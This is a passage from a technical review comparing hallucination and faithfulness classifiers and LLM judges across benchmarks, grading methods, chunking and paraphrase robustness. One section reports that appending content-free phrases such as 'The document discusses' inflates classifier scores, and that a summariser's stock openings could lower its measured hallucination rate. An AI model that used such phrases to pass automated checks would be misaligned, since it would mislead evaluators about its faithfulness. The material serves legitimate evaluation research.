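For a mix of ordinary and borderline texts, then, about 90% is a reasonable guess at the highest agreement a classifier could reach by applying the definition of faithfulness correctly. The verifiers in Seo and colleagues' comparison still fell well short of that. The best scored 76.0 on the original labels and 86.0 after the cleaning, so bad or ambiguous labels explain about 10 of the 24 points between its original score and 100.

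The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If they share a habit, such as passing a summary with one bad sentence, they will agree and still be wrong. The limit for a strict classifier will then be lower than their agreement suggests. A classifier that had learned the same habit could score above the limit.

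## Benchmark tests: how often classifiers match human labels

A flawless classifier could match about 90% of human labels, and the classifiers in use fall well short of that. Across four public test sets, HHEM-2.1-Open averages 66% balanced accuracy and MiniCheck-7B averages 74%. Scores vary widely around these averages, depending on which models wrote the texts, how the test's creators chose those texts, and whether the classifier grades whole responses or single claims.

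### The test sets

AggreFact, the oldest of the four, is a collection of news summaries with human labels. The results below cover only the summaries written by fine-tuned versions of T5, BART and PEGASUS, all of which predate ChatGPT.

RAGTruth contains responses from six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama-2, and Mistral-7B. The models answered questions from retrieved passages, summarised news and turned structured data into prose. The test split has 2,675 usable responses, about 900 per task, and annotators found unsupported content in 943 of them (35%).

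TofuEval consists of dialogue summaries, each focused on one topic, written by models including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna and WizardLM. The results below are for the part based on MeetingBank, a set of meeting transcripts. The fourth test set, FaithBench, has 750 summaries of passages on which earlier judges often disagreed.

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets, including AggreFact, RAGTruth, TofuEval and others that contain answers to search queries and claims from Wikipedia. Its test split had about 13,000 items before the MiniCheck team added RAGTruth. The team describes the labellers of all 11 datasets as experts, although Seo and colleagues found that about 7% of their sample was mislabelled. Each item has one or more documents, one claim and a yes-or-no label. In most of the datasets, the claim is a single sentence from a longer response. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that a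 classifier grades sentences well, but a hallucination rate usually depends on verdicts about whole summaries.

### Accuracy on four datasets

Tamber and colleagues ran trained classifiers and LLM judges on all four test sets. The table gives balanced accuracy (%) for response-wise grading. The last four rows are LLM judges, prompted to reason step by step.

| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench | Average |
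|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 62.5 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 | 63.7 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 58.2 |
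| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |

On AggreFact, the six trained classifiers score within about 7 points of each other, and MiniCheck-7B matches GPT-4o. Their scores differ more on text by newer models. HHEM-1.0-Open drops from 78.9% on AggreFact to 53.4% on RAGTruth, barely above chance, while MiniCheck-7B stays near 79%. Good results on summaries from before ChatGPT are therefore weak evidence that a classifier can grade later models. The same concern now applies to RAGTruth and TofuEval, whose texts come from 2023 models.

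Model size explains only part of the spread in scores. HHEM-2.1-Open averages 3 points higher than TrueTeacher with 110 million parameters, a hundredth as many. HHEM-2.1-Open was trained partly on RAGTruth data, but it still scored 15 points below MiniCheck-7B on that benchmark.

Specialised training helps a model of a given size. Llama-3.1-8B averages 58.2% as an LLM judge, 15 points less than the slightly smaller MiniCheck-7B. The largest LLM judges do better than any of the classifiers, but their scores can depend on the prompt. On the TofuEval meetings, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 83.4% with the step-by-step prompt and 68.8% with a prompt from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between judges in the table. GPT-4o's average changed by less than one point between the same two prompts.

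FaithBench lowers every average. Without it, HHEM-2.1-Open averages 70%, MiniCheck-7B 79% and GPT-4o 82%.

### Why scores on FaithBench are close to chance

HHEM-2.1-Open has a balanced accuracy of 52.6% on FaithBench because it passes almost every summary, including those with clear hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators had chosen, then kept only the clear cases, 396 unwanted and 203 consistent. Given these counts, HHEM's balanced accuracy and its macro-F1 of 32.9% are possible only if it missed about 92% of the unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged about 3% of the consistent ones.

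Bao and colleagues had included the questionable and benign summaries when they scored HHEM, and got nearly the same result, 52.0%. The best system they tested reached 62.3%. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted summaries that the detector passed as consistent. The smaller MiniCheck models were more prone to false alarms on consistent summaries, which made up between 24% and 30% of their mistakes.

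The scores are low partly because of how the team chose the passages. It selected passages on which five judges disagreed about at least seven of ten summaries. The judges were HHEM-2.1-Open, Google's TrueTeacher and True-NLI classifiers, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as LLM judges. When five judges disagree on a two-way verdict, at least one of them is wrong, so at most 80% of their verdicts on that summary can be right. If a passage has seven disputed summaries and all five judges are right about the other three, their average accuracy on the passage is at most 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%. If the verdicts on each disputed summary split three to two, it is at most 72%.

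The selection therefore limits the average score of these five judges, whatever their accuracy on other texts. Tamber and colleagues warn that HHEM and the other judges involved may score lower on FaithBench for this reason. It is probably not the main reason, because the summaries seem to be hard for classifiers in general. Among classifiers not used in the selection, AlignScore and HHEM-1.0-Open scored lower than HHEM-2.1-Open, and MiniCheck-7B scored only 3 points higher.

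Because FaithBench selects for contested summaries, its scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary text. A judge that is right on 55% of contested summaries and 95% of the rest would be right 91% of the time overall if one summary in ten were contested. It would get the same FaithBench score as a judge that is right 55% of the time on everything. The passages are also short, mostly between 106 and 380 words, so the scores are no guide to accuracy on long documents.

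FaithBench measures performance on contested cases, which can matter a great deal when comparing strong language models. If two models rarely make obvious errors, most of the difference between their hallucination rates may come from summaries on which judges disagree. FaithBench also shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict on hard cases; for example, a judge that misses 92% of the clear hallucinations in them is too lenient for such cases.

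### Grading claim by claim

Claim-wise grading raises HHEM-2.1-Open's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%. By the same calculation as before, the miss rate falls from about 92% to about 40%, which outweighs the rise in the false-alarm rate from about 3% to about 27%.

Both changes follow from the rule that one failed claim fails the whole summary. A classifier can miss an invented detail in an otherwise accurate summary but may catch it when checking that claim separately. But each additional claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 26% of fully supported summaries with ten claims (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

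Claim-wise grading therefore helps when a classifier misses many hallucinations, but it can lower accuracy otherwise. The next table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, when Tamber and colleagues switched from response-wise to claim-wise grading.

| Classifier | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | −3.4 | +3.3 | −8.5 | +14.1 |
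| AlignScore (large) | +1.2 | +15.1 | −1.3 | +12.5 |
| TrueTeacher | −5.8 | −5.1 | +1.1 | +6.5 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | +1.5 | +4.2 | +13.2 | +6.6 |
| MiniCheck-7B | −5.6 | −6.1 | −1.9 | +4.4 |

All five classifiers gain on FaithBench, but MiniCheck-7B, the most accurate of them, loses on the other three datasets. HHEM-2.1-Open loses 8.5 points on the TofuEval meetings. The ranking of the classifiers can also change. HHEM-2.1-Open averages 3 points more than the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck with response-wise grading, but almost 2 points less with claim-wise grading. An accuracy figure means little without the grading method, and a figure for one method is not good evidence that a leaderboard using the other is reliable.

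### Similar accuracy, different verdicts

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can disagree about which texts are unsupported. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested two LLM judges (GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo) and three trained classifiers (MiniCheck-7B and smaller MiniCheck models built on Flan-T5 and RoBERTa) on the validation data of LLM-AggreFact. They split one of its 11 datasets, RAGTruth, into four because it contains four distinct kinds of material, which gave them 14 subsets.

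MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%, but often flagged different claims as unsupported. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap on each of 14 subsets by dividing the number of claims flagged by both judges by the number flagged by at least one. The overlap was below 50% on 5 subsets and below 65% on 9. If two judges flag the same number of claims, an overlap of 50% means that a third of the claims flagged by each judge were not flagged by the other. A developer who reads the flagged claims to find out what a language model gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the judge.

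Low overlap is expected from judges of this accuracy if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two judges each miss 23% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 23% of supported ones, independently of each other. If half of the claims are unsupported, the overlap is 48%. If only a tenth are, most flags are false alarms, and the overlap falls to 23%. Consistent with this, Godbole and Jia found the lowest overlap on subsets where fewer than a quarter of the claims were unsupported. Unsupported claims are usually this rare when a judge grades strong language models.

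They also found that two graders with similar balanced accuracy can differ in how often they miss unsupported claims and how often they wrongly flag supported ones. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions from specialists, GPT-4-turbo missed 47% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 32% of the supported ones. MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse error rates, so the two tied on balanced accuracy. On FactCheck-GPT, their balanced accuracy was again close, at 77.7% for MiniCheck-7B and 80% for GPT-4-turbo, but MiniCheck-7B's two error rates were 26 points apart, compared with 11 points for GPT-4-turbo.

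The imbalance between misses and false alarms also varies by dataset. For both judges, the two rates differed by more than 20 points on 7 of the 14 subsets. Misses were the bigger problem overall, exceeding false alarms by more than 10 points on 9 subsets. Since a judge that is lenient on one kind of text may be strict on another, Godbole and Jia advise users to check its verdicts by hand on their own material first.

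### Trained classifiers against newer language models

Bespoke Labs' MiniCheck-7B ranked first on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard when it was released in 2024, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. The language models were given instructions but no worked examples, and such examples help them considerably.

Seo and colleagues wrote a prompt with nine examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". They took the examples from an NLI dataset and their own synthetic data, and checked that neither source overlapped with the test items. The table shows macro-F1 on ClearFacts, their cleaned-up dataset.

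| Judge | No examples | Nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 81.2 | not applicable |

Qwen2.5-32B tied with MiniCheck-7B without examples and outscored it with them. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model compared that was close to MiniCheck-7B in size, scored well below it with or without examples. The choice of examples mattered little. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine examples.

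GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash helped to find the label errors that Seo and colleagues corrected, so ClearFacts may favour them. This concern doesn't apply to o1 and Qwen2.5-32B, which also score higher than MiniCheck-7B. With examples, o1 leads MiniCheck-7B by about 4 points on the 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact, but by more than 10 on CoverBench and Hover, which require a judge to read tables or combine facts from several documents. The overall ClearFacts scores therefore exaggerate MiniCheck's disadvantage on ordinary summaries.

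Classifiers have also improved since 2024. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter classifier on 15,660 synthetic examples. Language models made the examples by writing a supported text for each document, then inserting one of six types of error, such as a wrong entity or a reversed cause and effect. The classifier, InFi-Checker, checks a text sentence by sentence and outputs the evidence from the source, the type of error, an explanation and a correction.

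Bai and colleagues compared it with other judges on six datasets of search answers, expert questions and dialogue summaries. Most of these datasets are also part of LLM-AggreFact.

| Judge | Kind | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 85.9 |
| o3 | LLM judge | 84.8 |
| InFi-Checker (Qwen3-8B) | Trained classifier | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 83.7 |
| MiniCheck | Trained classifier | 81.4 |
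| AlignScore (large) | Trained classifier | 80.5 |
| FactCG | Trained classifier | 80.3 |
| ClearCheck | Trained classifier | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 78.0 |
| InFi-Checker (Llama-3.1-8B) | Trained classifier | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 72.5 |

Training raised Qwen3-8B by 11 points, to within about 2 points of GPT-5. But the two versions of InFi-Checker, trained on the same data, are 6 points apart, so much of the result depends on the underlying model. The older classifiers do better here than in Tamber and colleagues' comparison. AlignScore is only a point behind MiniCheck, but it was 15 points behind MiniCheck-7B on average when both graded whole responses.

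A new classifier's lead in the paper that introduces it may also be overstated. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck partly on synthetic claims that require combining several documents. In their own test on ClearFacts, it beat MiniCheck-7B 83.8 to 81.2, but in Bai and colleagues' test it finished 2 points behind MiniCheck. No other team has yet compared InFi-Checker with other classifiers. Its balanced accuracy at identifying the type of error was 92% on a benchmark made by the same procedure as its training data, but 82% when DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the errors. That was still far above the best LLM judge's 45%.

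The additional output also makes InFi-Checker slow and expensive for a classifier. It took 34 to 38 seconds per text, compared with about 50 seconds for the commercial language models. Grading 519 texts cost about $4, compared with $24 for GPT-5. This cost difference, a factor of about 6, is much smaller than the factor of 400 between GPT-4 and the small MiniCheck model in 2024.

### Decision models

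In 2026, several companies released decision models, which choose between predefined answers and give a probability for each. Like HHEM, they don't write text, but HHEM learned a single task in training, and its weights determine what counts as supported. A decision model, like an LLM judge, receives the question and the criteria for each answer with every request, so the same model can check a summary against its source, look for contradictions in an essay, or decide whether a response followed instructions. Decision models are also bigger than most hallucination classifiers, and the two with published sizes have 27 billion parameters each.

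*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares five classifiers with gpt-6-sol, a general language model from OpenAI. The tests cover five types of error, but only one, which uses the RAGTruth test split, concerns faithfulness. Under the criteria, each model had to flag any substantive claim that the source contradicts or doesn't reasonably support, even if the claim might be true.

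| Judge | Provider | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost of 2,675 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | Perplexity | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| gpt-6-sol | OpenAI | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| jev | TypeSafe AI | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| d1 | Liquid AI | 75.8% | 41% | 7% | $0.18 |
| clef | Cloudflare | 68.2% | 60% | 3% | $1.09 |
| gpt-6-luna | OpenAI | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | $0.44 |

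Two of the five decision models, pplx and jev, match gpt-6-sol on balanced accuracy at about 1% or 2% of its cost. However, the models make very different mistakes, as did the judges that Godbole and Jia compared. pplx rarely flags a supported response but misses nearly a third of the unsupported ones. gpt-6-sol catches almost all unsupported responses but wrongly flags more than a quarter of the supported ones. A user who wants to stop bad answers from reaching customers would prefer gpt-6-sol, while one who pays staff to review every flagged answer might prefer pplx.

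The tie also disappears when the results are split by task. On data-to-text responses, pplx scores 86% and gpt-6-sol 79%. On summaries, which most hallucination leaderboards use, gpt-6-sol scores 82%, jev 74% and pplx 72%. MiniCheck-7B scored 79.4% on RAGTruth summaries in Tamber and colleagues' test. If both teams used the same summaries, MiniCheck-7B, a purpose-trained classifier from 2024, is still better at this task than the decision models of 2026.

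Splitting the results by the model that wrote the response also raises doubt about pplx. It scores 85% on responses by Llama-2 and Mistral-7B but only 54% on those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where jev scores 66% and gpt-6-sol 80%. The GPT models probably made fewer errors, so the 54% is probably based on a small number of unsupported responses. Even so, it is a reason not to rely on the overall pplx score for text from strong models, and the GPT models in RAGTruth are several generations old.

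Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per task and asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict without an explanation. gpt-6-sol might do better with another prompt or with worked examples, since the prompt substantially affected Qwen-2.5-72B's results in the earlier comparison.

Decision models are cheap enough to combine. Liu and colleagues tested a cascade that uses the most accurate model's verdict unless that model gives it a low probability, in which case it uses the next model's. On RAGTruth, the best version used jev's verdict for the 20% of responses on which pplx was least confident, and pplx's for the rest. Its balanced accuracy was 84.6%, about 2 points above both pplx alone and gpt-6-sol, at 1.25% of gpt-6-sol's cost. A majority vote among the three best decision models did worse than pplx alone, because two weaker models could outvote the strongest.

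The 84.6% is somewhat too high because the researchers chose the 20% share by trying different values on the test items. When they chose the share on four-fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, the cascade scored 84.2%. It was still reliably better than pplx alone, but its lead over gpt-6-sol (1.6 points, 95% interval −0.1 to 3.2) was no longer statistically significant. The researchers had still used all the items to choose the order of the models, so 84.2% may also be slightly too high.

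## Controlled analyses: what the classifiers miss and what they wrongly flag

An average such as 77% balanced accuracy combines easy and hard test items, so it doesn't show which ones a classifier gets wrong. To find out, researchers either sort the items by a property, such as how much wording a claim shares with its source, or change one thing about the items and compare the scores. Changing one thing gives stronger evidence, because items that differ in one property usually differ in others too.

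### Word overlap

A claim can copy most of its words from the source and still contradict it. One measure of shared wording is ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's pairs of adjacent words that also occur in the source.

| Claim | Supported? | Shared word pairs | ROUGE-2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council rejected the new bridge on Monday after a long debate | No | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| After arguing at length, councillors backed the crossing | Yes | 0 of 7 | 0% |

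A judge that relied on word overlap would miss unsupported claims that share many words with the source and wrongly flag supported claims that share few. Godbole and Jia looked for this pattern in the data they had used to compare MiniCheck and GPT judges. Within each task, they sorted the claims into five groups by ROUGE-2 precision. In summarisation and long-form question answering, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. All five judges also wrongly flagged more of the supported claims when overlap was low.

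The pattern is clear, but word overlap may not be its only cause. An unsupported claim with high overlap usually contains one small error in otherwise copied text, which a careful human reader could also miss. A supported claim with low overlap often requires some inference. A judge that did not rely on word overlap might therefore make errors on the same claims. Some labels are also wrong. If raters mislabelled a copied claim "unsupported" and the judge correctly passes it, the result counts as a miss.

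Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, including word overlap. They called a summary "easy" if the network labelled it correctly and with confidence, "hard" if the network was confidently wrong, and "medium" if the network was uncertain. They then scored the summaries with six automatic methods, including AlignScore, the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. All six did best on the easy summaries and much worse on the hard ones. AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini did better than the older methods on the medium ones.

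Part of this drop comes from how the groups were made. The hard group consists of summaries whose surface features point to the wrong label, so any method that uses those features even slightly will do worse there. Mislabelled summaries also tend to end up in this group, because the network is marked wrong when it predicts their correct label. The result is good evidence that benchmark averages depend on easy items, but it doesn't measure how much of a classifier's score comes from word overlap.

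Neither study tested a remedy. MiniCheck's synthetic training pairs should make surface features less useful, yet the smaller MiniCheck models still show the pattern. Godbole and Jia recommend that anyone validating a judge by hand sample claims across the whole range of overlap. A random sample of summaries that look copied would contain few of the paraphrases that judges wrongly flag.

### Evidence in different chunks

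Godbole and Jia's experiment on chunking is better controlled, because the classifier and the claims stay the same and only the way the document is presented changes. They ran MiniCheck-7B, which can read about 32,000 tokens at once, on whole documents and then on the same documents split into chunks of about 500 tokens, as the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck does. When the document is split, a claim's score is its highest score on any chunk.

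Suppose the claim is that a mayor opened a hospital and later closed it. The first chunk of an article reports the opening, and the sixth reports the closure. Neither chunk supports the whole claim, so an accurate classifier gives the claim a low score on both, perhaps 0.1 and 0.2. The final score is the maximum, 0.2, so the claim fails even though the article fully supports it. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because no single chunk contains all the evidence.

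The table shows the effect on documents longer than 500 words. The first figure in each cell is for the whole document, and the second is for chunks.

| Dataset | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 15.6% → 36.7% | 13.5% → 9.4% | 85.5% → 76.9% |
| RAGTruth data-to-text | 19.1% → 28.5% | 17.3% → 14.1% | 81.8% → 78.7% |
| TofuEval meetings | 9.4% → 18.0% | 36.3% → 30.4% | 77.1% → 75.8% |
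| RAGTruth CNN/Daily Mail | 6.6% → 14.0% | 38.6% → 30.3% | 77.4% → 77.8% |
| LFQA (long-form answers) | 5.7% → 8.0% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 81.6% → 80.7% |

When documents were split into chunks, MiniCheck-7B recognised only 63.3% of the supported WiCE claims, down from 84.4%. Across all 12 datasets with long documents, it called claims supported about 6 percentage points less often on average. False alarms rose on every dataset, while misses fell on all but one, where they stayed the same. Misses may have fallen because a chunk contains less text that could appear to support a false claim. The two changes partly cancelled out, so balanced accuracy fell by more than 2 points only on WiCE and the data-to-text responses, and a benchmark average would show little of the effect.

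To check whether scattered evidence was responsible, Godbole and Jia calculated each claim's ROUGE-2 precision against the whole document and subtracted the highest precision for any single chunk. A positive difference means that no chunk contains all the word pairs the claim shares with the document. Among claims with a positive difference, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from "supported" to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, and fewer than 5% in the other direction on every dataset. Among claims with a difference of zero, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed on 9 of the 11.

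Chunking also explains much of the gap between large and small classifiers on WiCE. On the full set of claims, MiniCheck-7B wrongly flags 15.7% of the supported ones when it is given whole documents and 35.7% when it is given chunks. The Flan-T5 version, which always gets chunks, wrongly flags 48.7%. The gap between the two models therefore falls from 33 points to 13 when both get chunks.

Newer classifiers address this by reading the whole document. When a document is still too long, another option is to retrieve only the relevant passages. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested this on European Court of Human Rights judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, their program finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds a few neighbouring sentences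 to each. The classifier scores the summary sentence against each of these passages, and the program keeps the highest score. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side raised MiniCheck-7B's average score on the legal summaries from 0.47 to 0.60, and AlignScore's from 0.36 to 0.64. MiniCheck-7B's average rose from 0.11 to 0.19 on the stories and fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, on the computer science papers. Mujahid and colleagues treat higher scores as an improvement, but they had no human labels for these summaries, so some of the increase could come from the classifiers passing unsupported sentences. Still, 0.19 is suspiciously low for story summaries written by experts. A sentence that sums up a plot often draws on events many pages apart, which a snippet of a few sentences can't cover.

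### Claims that need several steps

A classifier may fail to combine the evidence even when it has all of it. Seo and colleagues broke down the scores on their cleaned dataset, ClearFacts, by source. SciFact contains scientific claims and research abstracts, while Hover and CoverBench are the two sources that require combining facts or reading tables. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Judge | LLM-AggreFact datasets | SciFact | Hover | CoverBench |
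|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with nine examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on NLI data | 80.8 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| ClearCheck | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck-7B is furthest behind o1 on CoverBench, where it is not much better than guessing.

Seo and colleagues tried to fix this with the training data for ClearCheck. A language model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it, and answers the question from another article. For example, the first article might say that computers can execute programs, and the second that a program is a set of instructions in a programming language. Both articles are then needed to support the statement that computers carry out instructions written in a programming language. To make unsupported examples, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed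 a detail in the statement.

ClearCheck is Llama-3.1-8B trained on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from an NLI dataset. It scored 7.5 points higher on CoverBench and 5.4 higher on Hover than the same model trained only on the NLI data, with almost no change on the LLM-AggreFact datasets. CoverBench has only 238 items and Hover only 281, so each score has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. The gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

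Adding multi-step examples may not be enough on its own. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck on two versions of each answer, one with only the verdict and one with step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. Training it on the verdicts alone lowered its overall score on ClearFacts from 83.8 to 80.9, slightly below the 81.1 of the model trained without multi-step examples. Once trained on both versions, ClearCheck scored the same whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning therefore seems to help during training, and users can leave it out afterwards to save time.

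ClearCheck also uses a different base model from MiniCheck-7B. When Seo and colleagues repeated the training with MiniCheck's base model, InternLM2.5-7B, the resulting model scored 82.8 without written reasoning, compared with MiniCheck's 81.2. Only 1.6 points of ClearCheck's lead can therefore clearly be attributed to its training. ClearCheck is still 9 points behind o1 on CoverBench. Part of that gap may come from difficulty reading tables, which more training on combining Wikipedia articles would not necessarily fix.

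### Rewording, negation and empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace tested classifiers on summaries that human annotators had marked as inconsistent with the source and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the inconsistent summaries without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or simplifying them. A good classifier's score should rise for the corrected version and stay about the same for the rewrites.

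Most of the methods responded to the corrections, but several responded about as much to changes that corrected nothing. Adding a random source sentence to an inconsistent summary raised the scores of AlignScore, MiniCheck and other methods, often by as much as correcting the error. Methods such as SummaC average scores across the summary's sentences, so each supported sentence added raises the average while the error remains.

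MiniCheck was especially sensitive to negation. In one pair, the original summary says that the author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day. The rewrite says that the author did not realise the test was not on the day they thought. Rewrites like this often lowered the score even though the meaning was nearly the same. Ramprasad and Wallace didn't have people check GPT-4's rewrites, and a few may have changed the meaning.

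They also tried to raise scores with phrases that add no information. One was "the document discusses", which they chose after looking for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries. The other was a statement that the document supports the summary. Appending either phrase to a summary raised the average score of most of the specialised methods by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. The phrases alone, without a summary, scored more than 0.2 higher on average than the actual summaries.

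In an example that Ramprasad and Wallace picked for its large effect, adding "The document discusses" to a claim that water has "structural memory" raised MiniCheck's score from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold. In another example, AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would change the verdict. Ramprasad and Wallace report average scores, not how many verdicts changed, so the effect on a hallucination rate is unknown.

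The result could matter even if nobody tries to cheat. Language models often begin summaries with a similar phrase, and several summaries in FaithBench open with "The passage describes" or "The passage provides information about". If such openings also raise scores, a model that often uses them would have a lower measured hallucination rate without being more faithful. They may not, since the experiment added its phrases at the end, but it would be easy to check by deleting the openings and grading the summaries again.

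These experiments used the smaller MiniCheck model and other systems from 2024 or earlier. Mujahid and colleagues repeated the rewriting test in 2025 with MiniCheck-7B and long documents. GPT-4o made seven kinds of edit, including paraphrases, simpler wording, synonyms, shorter versions and equivalent negations. MiniCheck-7B's scores changed very little for most edits, but negation was again the main exception, particularly in the legal summaries. AlignScore was much less stable on legal text, where paraphrasing, shortening and negation all caused large drops in its scores.

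MiniCheck-7B's scores were stable partly because they were already low. They averaged between 0.11 and 0.19 on the stories and computer science papers in the retrieval test, so they had little room to fall. Scores for the legal summaries averaged around 0.5, and negation had the largest effect there. Mujahid and colleagues used an NLI model to check that the edits preserved the meaning, but NLI models can also mishandle negation, so some edits may have changed the meaning.

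One remedy is to train the classifier to give paraphrases the same verdict. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, made paraphrases of the training data by translating them into French and back. Let *y* be the correct label, *p* the classifier's predicted probability of support for the original, and *p*′ its prediction for the paraphrase. Training minimises the usual error on the originals,

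CE(*y*, *p*), subject to *J*(*p*, *p*′) ≤ ε₁ and CE(*y*, *p*′) ≤ ε₂.

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. *J* measures how far apart the two predictions are and is zero when they are equal. The first constraint requires consistent predictions, and the second requires correct ones on the paraphrase. Each constraint has a penalty weight that increases during training while the classifier violates that constraint. Lin and colleagues set both tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂, to zero. Since *J* and CE are never negative, the weights can only grow, so training puts increasing emphasis on the paraphrases.

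The resulting classifier averaged an F1 of 79.7 on the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets, compared with 78.5 for FactCG, the best existing classifier in the comparison. With the same DeBERTa base model, FactCG scored 77.1, about 2.6 points below the new method. Nearly all of that gain came from three datasets (AggreFact-CNN, ExpertQA and the TofuEval meetings), and scores fell on two of the other eight. With Flan-T5 as the base model, the gain was only 0.6 points.

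These scores are for the original test claims, not paraphrases of them. The method is meant to keep the classifier from changing its verdict when a claim is reworded, but Lin and colleagues don't report how often the verdict changes. Translation into French and back also rarely turns a plain statement into a double negative, so the method may help little with the edits that MiniCheck handles worst.

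### Facts the source leaves unstated

Benign hallucinations are hard to classify because the source doesn't contain the information needed to tell them from harmful ones. In one example from FaithBench's annotation guide, a passage on the University of Mississippi says that about 55% of undergraduates come from Mississippi, 23% of students are minorities, and international students come from 90 nations. The summary says that the university "has a diverse student body". The passage doesn't assess diversity, but a reader could reasonably infer it, so Bao and colleagues label the claim benign.

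Another reader could object that 23% is not a large share for an American university, and the passage gives no figures for other universities that would settle the question. A classifier that only compares the two texts can detect that the judgement is missing from the source, but it can't determine whether the judgement is reasonable. Its single score also has no separate value for "absent but acceptable", and human raters agree less often once benign cases are involved.

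Judges treat such cases differently, as Seo and colleagues' ambiguous items show. The table gives the share of items that each judge marked as supported, separately for those that depend on outside knowledge and those that depend on rounding.

| Judge | Knowledge items (32) | Numerical items (16) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 59% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 56% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 91% | 88% |
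| o1, no examples | 84% | 100% |
| o1, nine examples | 53% | 94% |

These results measure strictness, not accuracy, because the items have no clearly correct label. MiniCheck-7B is stricter than GPT-4o about how much the source must state. Adding a few examples to the prompt changed how o1 treated missing knowledge but made little difference to how it treated rounding. Users can therefore adjust an LLM judge's policy on unstated facts, at least partly, by changing its prompt. MiniCheck takes no such instructions, so a different policy would require more training or a separate step that checks flagged claims against outside sources.

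An LLM judge's greater knowledge can also lead it to ignore the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia articles altered to replace a true fact with a false one. The judge should have scored the false claim above the true one, because the altered article supported only the false claim. It put them in the wrong order in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles, so it usually followed the source even when the source contradicted what it had learned. The risk is greatest for fiction, recent events and documents that contain mistakes.

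### Changes of subject, format and language

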